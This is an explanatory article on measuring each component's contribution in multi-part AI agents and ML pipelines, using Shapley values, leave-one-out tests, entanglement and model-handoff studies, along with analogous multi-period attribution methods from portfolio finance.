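An equal split is reasonable when people have to share a prize that neither could have won alone. A planner and a verifier have no claim to a prize, so the case for splitting credit equally between them is weaker. Developers usually want to know what will happen if they change something, and systems with the same Shapley values can respond very differently to the same change. In the table below, each agent solves 40% of requests without either part.

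| Agent | Planner only | Verifier only | Both | Interaction | Shapley values (planner, verifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts help each other | 50% | 45% | 75% | +20 | 20, 15 |
| Parts work independently | 60% | 55% | 75% | 0 | 20, 15 |
| Parts do overlapping work | 70% | 65% | 75% | −20 | 20, 15 |

Suppose the verifier is slow and the shop is thinking of switching it off. The first agent would lose 25 points, the second 15 and the third 5. The verifier's Shapley value is 15 in all three, so it matches the loss only when the parts work independently, as they do in the second agent.

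Interaction indices measure the effect that components produce together. The Shapley interaction index calculates the interaction between two components in the presence of each possible group of the other components, then averages the results. With only two components there are no others, so the index is 20. If the shop also had a choice between an old and a new executor, and the interaction were 20 points with the old one and 4 with the new one, the index would be 12. Because the index is an average, it can hide an interaction that matters in only one version of the system.

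For this agent, the Shapley interaction index gives 20 points to the planner, 15 to the verifier and 20 to the pair, which add up to more than the total gain of 35. A related measure, the Shapley–Taylor index, divides the total gain, giving 10 points to the planner, 5 to the verifier and 20 to the pair.

Interactions are harder to measure than Shapley values. If the shop tests each of the four versions on a separate sample of 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 3.0 points for the interaction and about 1.5 for the planner's Shapley value. With 100 requests per version, the errors grow to about 9.6 and 4.8 points, so an interaction of 20 points barely exceeds the usual threshold of two standard errors. Using the same requests for every version usually helps, because differences in difficulty between requests partly cancel out.

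### Shapley values for the modules of an agent

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used Shapley values to compare language models in different roles within an agent. Their benchmark, CapaBench (called ShapleyFlow in its 2026 version), divides the agent into four modules, each a language model with its own prompt. The planning module breaks the instruction into steps. The reasoning module uses the latest observation to decide what to do next, and the action module turns that decision into a command. After a failure, the reflection module looks for what went wrong.

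Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, runs all four modules by default. To test another model, Yang and colleagues put it into all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of modules, from none to all four. They tested nine models on 1,545 tasks of seven types. Since the all-Llama agent is the same in every comparison, the tests involved 136 different agents and roughly 210,000 task attempts, even if each agent tried each task only once.

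The module that mattered most depended on the task. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama in all four modules raised success at formal theorem proving by 79.8 points, of which 66.0 were credited to the action module. For operating-system commands, the gain was 59.8 points, of which 45.8 were credited to reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent has to learn most of what it needs for operating-system tasks as it works, so interpreting each response matters more than planning ahead. Reflection was never credited with more than 6.9 points for any model or task type. One possible reason they give is that a model often can't find the cause of its own mistake without outside help.

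They also used the Shapley values to recommend a combination of models for each type of task:

| Task type | Llama3-8B in every module | Best single model in every module | Recommended combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 26.3% | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Travel planning | 58.7% | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Flight booking | 19.9% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |
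| Robot cooperation (reward score) | 8.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Operating-system commands | 1.0% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that modules with high Shapley values consistently improve performance when developers combine them. The improvement over the all-Llama agent is very large. But a developer could also use the best single model for every module. Compared with that, the recommended combinations scored 1.5 to 5.8 points higher on four types of task, the same on two and 2.8 points lower on mathematics. The largest gain, in shopping, was measured on only 110 tasks, so chance could explain it.

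The shopping results also show why adding the components' Shapley values may not predict how well a combination performs. GLM-4-air had the highest values for planning and reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B for action and GPT-4 Turbo for reflection. Those four values total 36.3 points, which would take the agent from 26.3% to 62.6%, but the recommended combination reached 43.3%. Each value came from agents that contained only Llama and one other model, so none measured how GLM's plans work with Qwen's actions.

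Other evidence in the paper supports the values more directly. Yang and colleagues took 238 algebra problems that agents had solved, split the work into 2,180 steps, and had another model grade each tested model on those steps. The grades correlated with the Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action, so a model with a high value for planning also tended to write better plans when tested separately. These correlations cover only a few models. Because the steps all came from successful attempts, the correlations also don't show whether the values reflect how well a module recovers from an earlier module's mistake.

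### A weak baseline

Yang and colleagues chose Llama3-8B because it is free to use and cheap to run, and because they considered its success rates moderate enough to leave room for improvement. "Moderate" fits its score of 58.7% on travel planning better than its 1.0% on operating-system commands.

Every value is relative to Llama3-8B. A value of 2 points for planning means that using the tested model for planning instead of Llama adds 2 points on average, not that planning itself contributes 2 points to the agent. In many of the combinations being averaged, Llama still runs the other modules. In theorem proving, no model received more than 2.5 points for planning. Good plans may matter little there, or Llama's action module may have been too weak to carry them out. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but the 16 separate results for each model could.

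To check the effect of the baseline, Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default model. They then compared every pair of tested models and found that the same one still ranked higher in 91.67% of pairs for reasoning, 86.11% for action, 72.22% for planning and 58.33% for reflection. They conclude that the rankings are largely robust. This is fair for reasoning and action, but the 58.33% for reflection is not much better than the 50% that random rankings would give.

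The paper suggests that reflection may be more sensitive to the default model or that the module needs improvement, but random variation may be enough to explain the difference in rankings. There were only 100 robot tasks, and with Llama as the default, the nine models' values for reflection ranged from −1.2 to +1.7 points. Even if the rankings had stayed the same, a test this small would have had trouble showing it.

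The best reply to complaints about the baseline is to choose one that matches the decision being made. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, argue that an agent in a multi-agent system is important only relative to a particular change and measure of success. They compared removing agents, replacing their models and improving their prompts, mainly in systems running GPT-5.4. For replacement, they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that a developer might consider switching to, so developers can act on the result directly. Knowing that their agent beats one running on Llama3-8B would help them little, because that model is far behind anything they would use in 2026.

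### Parts that the system can't do without

Removing a component is a poor test when the system can't run without it. A common solution is to give every combination that can't run a score of zero. Lu and colleagues warn that this mixes up how much an agent helps with the task and whether the system needs it to run.

All four versions of the shop's agent so far have included the executor. Suppose the developers count it as a third component and give every version without it a score of zero. There are then 75 points to divide, and the Shapley values are 54.2 for the executor, 11.7 for the planner and 9.2 for the verifier. The planner works exactly as before, but its credit drops from 20 points to 11.7 because it arrives before the executor in half of the possible orders and adds nothing in those.

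No customer will use an agent that has a planner but no executor, so there is little reason to let such combinations influence the result. The simplest solution is to keep the executor in place and divide only the 35 points that the other parts add, which brings back the values of 20 and 15. Lu and colleagues similarly recalculated Shapley values with the essential agent always present. Other methods take the system's structure into account. Owen values are calculated by grouping the components before dividing the credit, and Myerson values by using a graph of which components connect. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, both usually ranked agents much as Shapley values did, with average rank correlations of at least 0.76.

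Replacing the model behind a component also avoids the problem, because the role remains filled. Lu and colleagues compared how evenly the methods spread credit among agents in PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, on a scale from 0 (one agent gets all the credit) to 1 (all agents get equal shares). In systems led by an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others, removal scored 0.58 and replacement scored 0.93. Much of the orchestrator's apparent importance came from the system's dependence on having one.

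A method that needs less computation is to ask a language model what would have happened without a given agent. Lu and colleagues also tested this, and it worked badly. The models used as judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because they predicted success where the system failed. For systems with a central orchestrator, all four judge models predicted success rates less accurately than always guessing the average would have. GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

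### The cost of testing every combination

Each additional component doubles the number of combinations to test. Four components have 16 combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Each combination has to run on enough tasks to give a reliable success rate.

For larger systems, the developers can choose some of the orders at random, add the components in each of those orders and average the changes. In the two-part example, the planner adds either 10 or 30 points depending on the order, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 10 points. A sample of 100 random orders would estimate the average with a standard error of 1 point, and halving that error would take four times as many orders. Uncertainty in the success rates themselves would add to this error.

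For a system with ten components, 100 sampled orders require testing at most 612 different combinations, about 60% of the full 1,024. With twenty components, they require at most 1,742 instead of more than a million. Sampling therefore makes the calculation possible for big systems, though it can still require testing many combinations.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes to avoid the extra runs by calculating each agent's contribution from the workflow that actually took place. According to a theorem in the paper, the result matches the Shapley value when the agents solve separate problems and the system combines their answers without any interaction. The paper tests this with three agents on medical questions in a workflow designed to meet those conditions. But when there is no interaction, an agent's Shapley value equals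 both what it adds alone and what the system loses without it. Agreement in that case is a useful check on the method, but no reason to trust it for a planner and verifier that depend on each other.

The most practical alternative is to remove or change one component at a time and leave everything else in place. This takes only *n* + 1 versions of a system with *n* components. Lu and colleagues compared this "leave-one-out" method with Shapley values on four benchmarks covering planning, office work, web research and programming. The average rank correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Changing the top-ranked agents first gave nearly the same results with either method's ranking.

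Leave-one-out undervalues components that can stand in for each other. In the office-work benchmark, two agents both handled customer records and email. Removing either one made little difference because the other could take over, so leave-one-out gave most agents values near zero. Shapley values also count the smaller teams in which only one of the two is present, and on this benchmark the correlation between the methods fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Leave-one-out still correctly shows whether developers can remove one agent, but its near-zero values don't mean that they can remove both.

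The kind of change being measured can matter more than the choice between Shapley values and leave-one-out. Lu and colleagues used three rankings to choose an agent, improved that agent's prompt, and averaged the resulting success rates over the benchmarks. The average was 44.2% when they ranked agents by Shapley values for removing them and 49.1% when they used Shapley values for improving their prompts. A leave-one-out ranking for prompt improvements led to 48.0% and used 79% fewer tokens for the attribution. An agent that the system can't do without may already have a good prompt that rewriting won't improve much.

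## Can a better component make the whole system worse?

A ranking of components shows developers where an improvement might help, but a component can improve by its own measure while the system gets worse. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool is meant to return the full price a customer paid, but leaves out the 20% sales tax. Engineers noticed the low refunds long ago and told the executor to add 20%, so a customer who paid $120 gets $120 back. Then another team corrects the tool, which now returns $120 and passes all of its own tests. The executor still adds 20%, so every refund is too high, and the customer who paid $120 gets $144.

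Researchers call it entanglement when one component's performance depends on the particular faults and tendencies of another. Entanglement is easy to repair when an engineer wrote the compensating rule into a prompt, but harder when a model learned the rule from data, because people may not know the rule exists.

### Correcting a captioning system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration using a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the image and gives each a score. A language model, far simpler than today's, turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks the best match.

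Building a better component to test whether it helps is expensive, so Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to imitate improved ones. Workers corrected the detector's lists of objects and activities. For the language model, they marked captions that were not fluent or made no sense, and the researchers removed these. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. After each correction, the later parts of the system ran as usual, and workers rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

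| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The reranker's advantage is limited, though, because only 80.8% of the images had a good caption among the top ten. Correcting all three components exceeded that limit, presumably because the earlier corrections gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

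Correcting the activities lowered the score, but only by a net seven captions in 1,000. That could be luck, because a net difference of seven would be typical if just 50 captions had switched between satisfactory and unsatisfactory at random. The average rating for language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model sometimes couldn't form a sensible sentence from correct verbs, and wrote phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

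Single images show the problem more clearly. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the detector also listed a computer that wasn't there, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Workers removed the computer from the list. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that this correction also raised the score for "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. According to Nushi and colleagues, the language model gave a bear wearing glasses a low probability, so it added a person wearing them. The detector's low score for "glasses" had hidden this weakness in the language model.

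### Why retraining may not help

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining the later components on the new outputs doesn't always fix the problem. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes a model better on its own test but makes a later model that uses its outputs worse, even after the later model is retrained.

To explain how this can happen, they split the later model's error into parts. Let *v* be the earlier model, *w* the later one, and L(*w*, *v*) the expected error of *w* when it works from *v*'s outputs. Let L* be the lowest error that any system could achieve on the task. Let *w*† be the best possible later model for *v*'s outputs, and *w*‡ the best one of the type that the developers use, such as a linear classifier. Then:

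L(w, v) − L* = [L(w†, v) − L*] + [L(w‡, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w‡, v)]

| Part of the error | Cause | How a better earlier model can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error, L(w†, v) − L* | The outputs of *v* lack something the task needs | An image model gets better at separating cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, so a later model can't tell breeds apart |
| Approximation error, L(w‡, v) − L(w†, v) | The later model is of too simple a type | More accurate outputs form a pattern that a straight line can't divide |
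| Estimation error, L(w, v) − L(w‡, v) | Training doesn't find the best model of that type | The new pattern is more complicated, and there are too few examples to learn it |

When the later model uses two earlier models, upstream error can also rise because the two no longer complement each other. Suppose the shop has two fraud detectors that never raise false alarms. In every 100 fraudulent requests, one catches the 40 that involve stolen cards and the other catches the 60 false damage claims, so together they catch all 100. The developers then replace the stolen-card detector with one that catches the same 60 false damage claims as the other detector. The new detector catches 20 more frauds than the old one, but the pair now catches only 60 instead of 100. Retraining the component that combines their answers can't recover the missing 40, because neither detector flags them.

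Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. The system converts disparity into distance, which other models use to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers compared a disparity model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity. The model trained on disparity had a lower average error on the disparity test, 1.21 against 1.28. They retrained the detectors for each version and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms.

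| Detector | With the original disparity model | With the improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The losses for cars are small, but both detectors also lost about a point when the researchers scored them on a view from above. Wu and colleagues attribute these losses to upstream error. Distance equals a camera constant divided by disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a larger error in distance for objects farther away. With a constant of 400, misreading a disparity of 40 as 39 changes an object's estimated distance from 10 metres to 10.3, but misreading 10 as 9 changes it from 40 metres to 44.4. The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

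Pedestrian detection should have improved, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When the researchers retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the improved disparity model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1. This supports their view that the problem was how the detectors learned. However, Point-RCNN had scored 34.4 with the original disparity model and training, so the two changes together did not improve its score.

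### Changing the model inside an agent

The captioning and driving systems used specialised models, each trained for one job. Today's agents mostly use general language models, and developers replace these far more often than they retrain them. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, tested many such combinations on scientific research tasks. Two of their harnesses ran with the same two models, which makes a direct comparison possible. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, while Smolagents Coder has the model act by writing code. Their average scores on three coding benchmarks were:

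| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| Smolagents Coder | 39.6 | 30.9 |

The same replacement raised the score by 8.8 points in one harness and lowered it by 8.7 in the other. These effects differ by 17.5 points, with a standard error of about 6 points implied by the reported intervals, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for workflows like ReAct's, which would make it less adaptable to others. They also report that several agents specialised for research did worse with GPT-5, but some of this evidence is weak. For example, their literature-review agent scored 86.2 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 85.9 with GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error.

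A low score after a switch to a different model family may mean that the harness parsed the new model's answers incorrectly, even if the answers were good. *MuninAI* (2026), an agent framework for research groups, could add a second model from the same family without changes to its harness, but a model from another family exposed two defects in the code that parses model output.

Developers don't always choose when the model in their system changes. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. The paper describes a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which a provider updates its model and the agent plans or uses tools differently, even though the team hasn't changed its own code or prompts.

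A new model can also inherit its predecessor's work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model start on programming tasks and a stronger one take over partway. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger model always started from the files the cheap model had edited, but only sometimes received the record of how the cheap model had worked. The table shows results for tasks that the cheap model hadn't finished by the switch, averaged over seven switching points.

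| Who did the work | Claude pair solved | GPT pair solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model throughout | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model took over with files and full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model took over with files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model throughout | 79.2% | 83.7% |

Switching to the stronger model helped in every case, but a handoff with the full record achieved only 47% of the possible gain for Claude and 36% for GPT. For Claude, discarding the cheap model's work and starting again with Opus solved more tasks and cost less, at $0.90 per task compared with $1.61 for the handoff.

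Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, offer a reason. They switched models between linked tasks, such as a series of purchases under one budget. Strong models that inherited a weak model's history did worse than with their own history, even when the earlier tasks had ended in the same successes and failures. The strong models had picked up the weak ones' habits. In shopping tasks, for example, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned its budget and checked its work about as rarely as the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B whose history it had inherited. Summarising the history raised its average success from 23.7% to 29.9%, still below its result without a switch. When the small model inherited from the large one, summarising cut success from 28.6% to 14.7%, probably because it removed useful information or good habits.

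### How a small change spreads

Before upgrading a component, developers would like to know which other components the change will affect. In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) propose measuring this from traces. They run a system several times on the same request and compare what each component produced. The distance between two outputs depends on their type. For categories, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. For sets of documents, it is the share of documents across both sets that appear in only one. For text, it measures how much the meanings differ.

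The sensitivity of a connection is the average ratio of the later component's change to the earlier component's change. If a query changes by 0.1 and the retrieved documents change by 0.3, the ratio is 3. Connections with an average above 1 amplify changes, and those below 1 reduce them. A sensitivity matrix lists these averages for every connection. Multiplying the averages along a path gives an estimate of how much a change affects a component several steps later.

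Nilayam and Nayak measured sensitivity in two commercial assistants and a public question-answering system. In one assistant, the sensitivity was 9.0 from a fast planning model to the reranker and 0.34 from the reranker to the model that writes the answer. Their product is about 3.1, close to the 3.0 they measured from the planner to the answer. The question-answering system searches twice. Changes in its first query roughly tripled in size by the second query (3.2), but changes in the documents the final model received shrank to less than a third of their size in its output (0.28).

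An average sensitivity can hide a threshold at which a small change in one component's output causes a large change in the next. In the other assistant, the connection from the query rewriter to the document search had an average sensitivity of 1.13 but a median of 0.65. Most changes shrank, but a few were amplified up to about sevenfold, for instance when one different word brought in different documents. QUIVER therefore also measures how much more often the later component's output changes when the earlier one's has changed. For this connection the figure was 0.994 out of 1, so almost any rewording altered the search results.

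Some changes make the system take a different path, such as an extra round of searching. Nilayam and Nayak call the smallest change that does this a bifurcation threshold. When they swapped the rewriter's prompt, 37.5% of runs took a different path, compared with 12.9% when they repeated requests without the swap. The rates aren't directly comparable, because for the swap they chose requests that were already close to a branching point. They estimated the threshold at a distance of about 0.25, but they tested few small changes, so the true threshold may be lower.

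The framework gives each connection a drift budget, the largest change in one component's output that is unlikely to move the next component beyond its usual variation. After an upgrade, developers would retest a component only if the change in its input exceeded the budget for that connection. This could save a lot of testing, but the budgets hold only for the system as measured, and whether a sensitivity is above or below 1 depends partly on how the developers define distance. The framework also measures only how much outputs change, not whether they get better or worse.

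### Do stronger models tolerate changes better?

A capable, flexible model might handle changes that would have confused the captioning system's language model. Wu and colleagues' formula partly supports this, because a more flexible model has less approximation error and one that learns from few examples has less estimation error. But flexibility can't restore information that the earlier component no longer passes on, such as the 40 frauds that neither detector reports.

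The answer-writing models in QUIVER have low sensitivities, which also looks like tolerance. But if a model's answers hardly change when it gets worse documents, they may also hardly change when it gets better ones, and then improving the retriever would help little.

Tests with recent models don't suggest that using a stronger model solves the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.7% of the programming tasks on its own but lost 16 points when it inherited Luna's files and record. A direct test would give the same altered inputs to models of increasing strength. Choi and colleagues came close by passing Qwen3.5-4B's history to both Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each did worse than with its own history, even after summarising. Stronger models do start from a higher score, so the system can still improve despite the loss.

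### Judging a component inside its system

A component's own score is therefore a poor guide to its contribution. In one of the two commercial assistants, the reranker's output varied more between identical requests than any other component's, but the model that writes the answer absorbed most of that variation. Nilayam and Nayak report that removing the reranker made answers better, more consistent and faster, though they give no figures for quality. The reranker could still have scored well on a test of ranking alone. In the captioning system, by contrast, improving the reranker helped more than any other single correction.

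Scoring components in isolation can also mislead when the test is out of date. In the other assistant, engineers had increased the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 20 without updating the expected answers, so three components appeared to miss their targets. Developers therefore need to test a fix inside the system. In simulated updates, *AgentEval*'s step scores caught 94% of regressions, and 88% of the warnings were correct.

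Even when the whole system improves, the component's better quality may not be the reason. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) discusses a monitor that warns an agent of trouble and tells it how to recover. Together, the warnings and recovery advice helped agents finish more tasks. But moving the same number of warnings to other moments made no detectable difference (the estimated benefit of the original timing was 0.88 points, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14). Most of the improvement seems to have come from the advice, so a more accurate monitor might add little. Zhang and Chang also examined 33 comparisons in which agents carried out whole tasks after a component was replaced. Only nine included documentation that the system still responded to the component's decisions in the same way.

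Blaming a component for a bad output requires a similar control, because the component may have done well with poor inputs. The captioning system once described "a blender sitting on top of a cake" when there was no blender. The detector had listed one with a low score of 0.57, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. To judge the reranker fairly, an investigator has to check whether it could have picked a better caption from the same set. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12 points higher on the programming tasks when it had the same files but not Luna's record. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily blame the model for a problem with its input.

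Testing a component on fixed inputs shows whether it is at fault only if the investigator knows what it should have done with them. Kästner and colleagues compare the captioning system with tax software, where each part has a specification that determines whether its output is right for a given input. A learned component usually has no such specification. Even in the simpler case of the shop's refund error, if nobody has decided whether the lookup tool's price should include tax, a test can show that the tool and the executor disagree but not which one is wrong.

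## Does the order of steps or upgrades change the attribution?

The Brinson formulas divide the result of a single period, but clients usually want to know what each decision contributed over several years. Suppose a fund returns 10% one year and 20% the next, while its benchmark returns 5% and then 10%. The fund's yearly leads of 5 and 10 points add up to 15. But $100 grows to $132 in the fund and $115.50 in the benchmark, so the fund is ahead by 16.5 points over the two years.

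Suppose also that the first year's excess came entirely from allocation and the second year's entirely from selection. The missing 1.5 points then consist of three half points. The $5 that allocation earned in the first year grew by 10% in the second, as the benchmark did, which added $0.50. Selection earned an extra 10% in the second year on the original $100, the $5 that the benchmark had gained, and the $5 that allocation had gained. Each $5 added another $0.50. The first $0.50 clearly belongs to allocation, and the second, earned on the benchmark's gain, belongs to selection. The third, earned on allocation's gain, required both decisions, so it is an interaction effect between years.

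### How analysts combine several years

Bacon sorts the usual solutions into two groups. Smoothing methods multiply each year's effects by a factor, chosen so that the results add up to the compounded excess. Cariño's method, from 1999, uses logarithms. Let Rₜ and Bₜ be the returns of the fund and the benchmark in year *t*. Each year then has a coefficient:

kₜ = [ln(1 + Rₜ) − ln(1 + Bₜ)] / (Rₜ − Bₜ)

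The same formula with the compounded returns gives a coefficient *k* for the whole period, and the factor for year *t* is kₜ/k. In the example, the factors are 1.150 and 1.075, so allocation gets 5.75 points and selection gets 10.75. Menchero's method keeps the factors as similar as possible from year to year. Its factors here are 1.105 and 1.098, so allocation gets 5.52 points and selection gets 10.98.

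Compounding methods carry each gain forward through time. Sáenz (2014), in *New Approaches to Institutional Portfolio Performance Attribution and Private Equity Risk*, sets out the rule that Frongello published in 2002. If Gₜ is a decision's effect in year *t* before any adjustment, its adjusted effect Fₜ is:

Fₜ = Gₜ × (1 + R₁) × … × (1 + Rₜ₋₁) + Bₜ × (F₁ + … + Fₜ₋₁)

Selection gets 10 × 1.10 = 11.0 points because it acted on a fund that had already grown by 10%. Allocation's original 5 points grow at the benchmark's 10% rate, which gives 5 × 1.10 = 5.5. The shared half point goes to the later decision. A method from GRAP, a French research group, gives the same result.

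If the two years had come in the opposite order, the fund would still have ended at $132, but selection would be credited with 10 × 1.05 = 10.5 points and allocation with 5 × 1.20 = 6.0.

| Method | Allocation | Selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the yearly figures | 5.00 | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| Cariño, either order | 5.75 | 10.75 | 16.50 |
| Menchero, either order | 5.52 | 10.98 | 16.50 |
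| Frongello and GRAP, allocation first | 5.50 | 11.00 | 16.50 |
| Frongello and GRAP, selection first | 6.00 | 10.50 | 16.50 |

A modified version of Frongello's rule splits the shared half point equally, which gives 5.75 and 10.75. These are the averages of the two orders, so they match the Shapley values. They also differ from Cariño's results by less than 0.01 points, even though Cariño's method uses logarithms and doesn't involve an order.

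Geometric attribution avoids the problem by using division to compare returns. In the first year, the fund's value relative to the benchmark rises by 1.10/1.05 − 1 = 4.76%, and in the second by 1.20/1.10 − 1 = 9.09%. Together they compound to 1.0476 × 1.0909 − 1 = 14.29%. Since $132 is 14.29% more than $115.50, there is no residual, and the order makes no difference. Bacon prefers this approach partly because it measures the excess against the benchmark portfolio's value at the end of the period, which is what the owner cares about. Spaulding points out that geometric effects link across periods without a residual but need a smoothing adjustment within each period.

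### Is order dependence a defect?

Menchero (2004), in *Multiperiod Arithmetic Attribution*, argued that a linking method should be intuitive, transparent and robust (giving reasonable results in any market). It should also meet four mathematical requirements: leave no residual, be able to link every effect ("fully linkable"), be consistent with how the analyst measures relative performance, by subtraction or division ("metric preserving"), and give the same results regardless of the order of the periods ("commutative"). Of the methods Menchero examined, only Menchero's own met all four. pybrinson's *Multi-period linking*, a guide to an attribution software library, lists that method as under patent until February 2024.

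The case for the commutative requirement is that the fund's final lead over its benchmark is the same in either order, so the credit should be too. Menchero adds that anyone who insists on order dependence must think geometric attribution is wrong, since it doesn't depend on order. Frongello, however, considers order dependence a strength. In the second year the manager actually had $110 to invest, not $105, and the extra 10% earned $11.

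Smoothing also changes earlier attributions. At the end of the first year, the analyst reports that allocation contributed 5 points. A year later, Cariño's method raises that contribution to 5.75, and it will change again after the third year. With Frongello's rule, the first-year figure stays at 5 and the second year adds 0.5. Sáenz notes that restating old figures makes it harder to write a consistent account of a portfolio's history.

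Jiang and Sáenz, in *The Associative Property of Attribution Linking*, propose another requirement, that linking months into quarters and then quarters into a year should give the same result as linking the months directly. The methods of Cariño and Frongello meet this requirement, but Menchero's doesn't, and Jiang and Sáenz conclude that it is invalid. Menchero's own list of requirements, however, rules out Frongello's method. Mathematical requirements can't settle the dispute when people disagree about which ones to impose. Sáenz describes the dispute as an argument of intuition with no universally accepted answer.

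The choice of method usually makes little difference to investors. Sáenz tested these methods on 25 years of monthly results from one institution's portfolio and found that they broadly agreed, though the gaps widened over longer periods. Leerink and van Breukelen, in *Multi-Period Performance Attribution*, constructed a share portfolio that beat its benchmark by 2.23 points in 2013. The methods of Cariño, Menchero and Frongello agreed to within 0.01 points on how much of this margin came from each decision. Bacon observes that clients have mostly not cared which method analysts use, as long as the figures add up.

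This agreement depends on the effects being small. The interaction between two excess returns of 1% is only 0.01 percentage points. Upgrades to an AI system can change its success rate by 20 percentage points or more, so the order can matter much more.

### Crediting upgrades in a release log

Many teams keep a release log that records the success rate before and after each upgrade. Suppose the online shop's retriever finds the right policy for 60% of questions, and its model then applies the policy correctly 50% of the time. The two rates multiply, so the system answers 30% of questions correctly. In March, the developers upgrade the retriever, which raises its rate to 90%. In June, they upgrade the model, which raises its rate to 80%, and the system then answers 72% of questions correctly.

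| Order of upgrades | Credit for the retriever | Credit for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 30% to 45%, +15 points | 45% to 72%, +27 points |
| Model first | 48% to 72%, +24 points | 30% to 48%, +18 points |

The upgrade that ships last gets more credit here because the two help each other, as the planner and verifier did. When two upgrades overlap, the one that ships first gets more. Suppose 8% of requests fail because customers mistype their order numbers. A lookup tool that tolerates typos would fix all of these failures, and so would a model that corrects them. Whichever ships first gets credit for all 8 percentage points, and the other gets none. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that such contradictions are natural because there is no single agreed quantity to estimate when several causes act together.

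Methods from finance can be applied here, though only as an illustration. In either order, the retriever upgrade multiplies the success rate by 1.5 and the model upgrade multiplies it by 1.6. The logarithms of these factors add up to the logarithm of the total 2.4-fold improvement, since ln 1.5 + ln 1.6 = 0.405 + 0.470 = 0.875. Cariño's method would divide the 42-point gain in proportion to these logarithms, giving the retriever 19.5 points and the model 22.5. Averaging each upgrade's gain over the two orders gives the same figures to one decimal place.

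This approach fails when a value is zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so pybrinson rejects any return of −100% or worse when it applies Cariño's method. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could pay no refunds before it had a refund tool, because no ratio describes an improvement from 0% to 50%.

The other limit is that upgrading one component can change the next one's success rate. Suppose the old retriever found the policy for 60 of 100 questions, and the model answered 48 of those correctly, or 80%. The new retriever finds the policy for 90, but the additional 30 questions are complicated and the model answers only 15 of them correctly, which lowers its success rate to 63 of 90, or 70%. The success rates still multiply to give the right total, but attributing the change with logarithms would assign a loss to the model, even though the model didn't change. Testing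 the model on the same questions before and after the upgrade avoids this, as it did for the router's agents.

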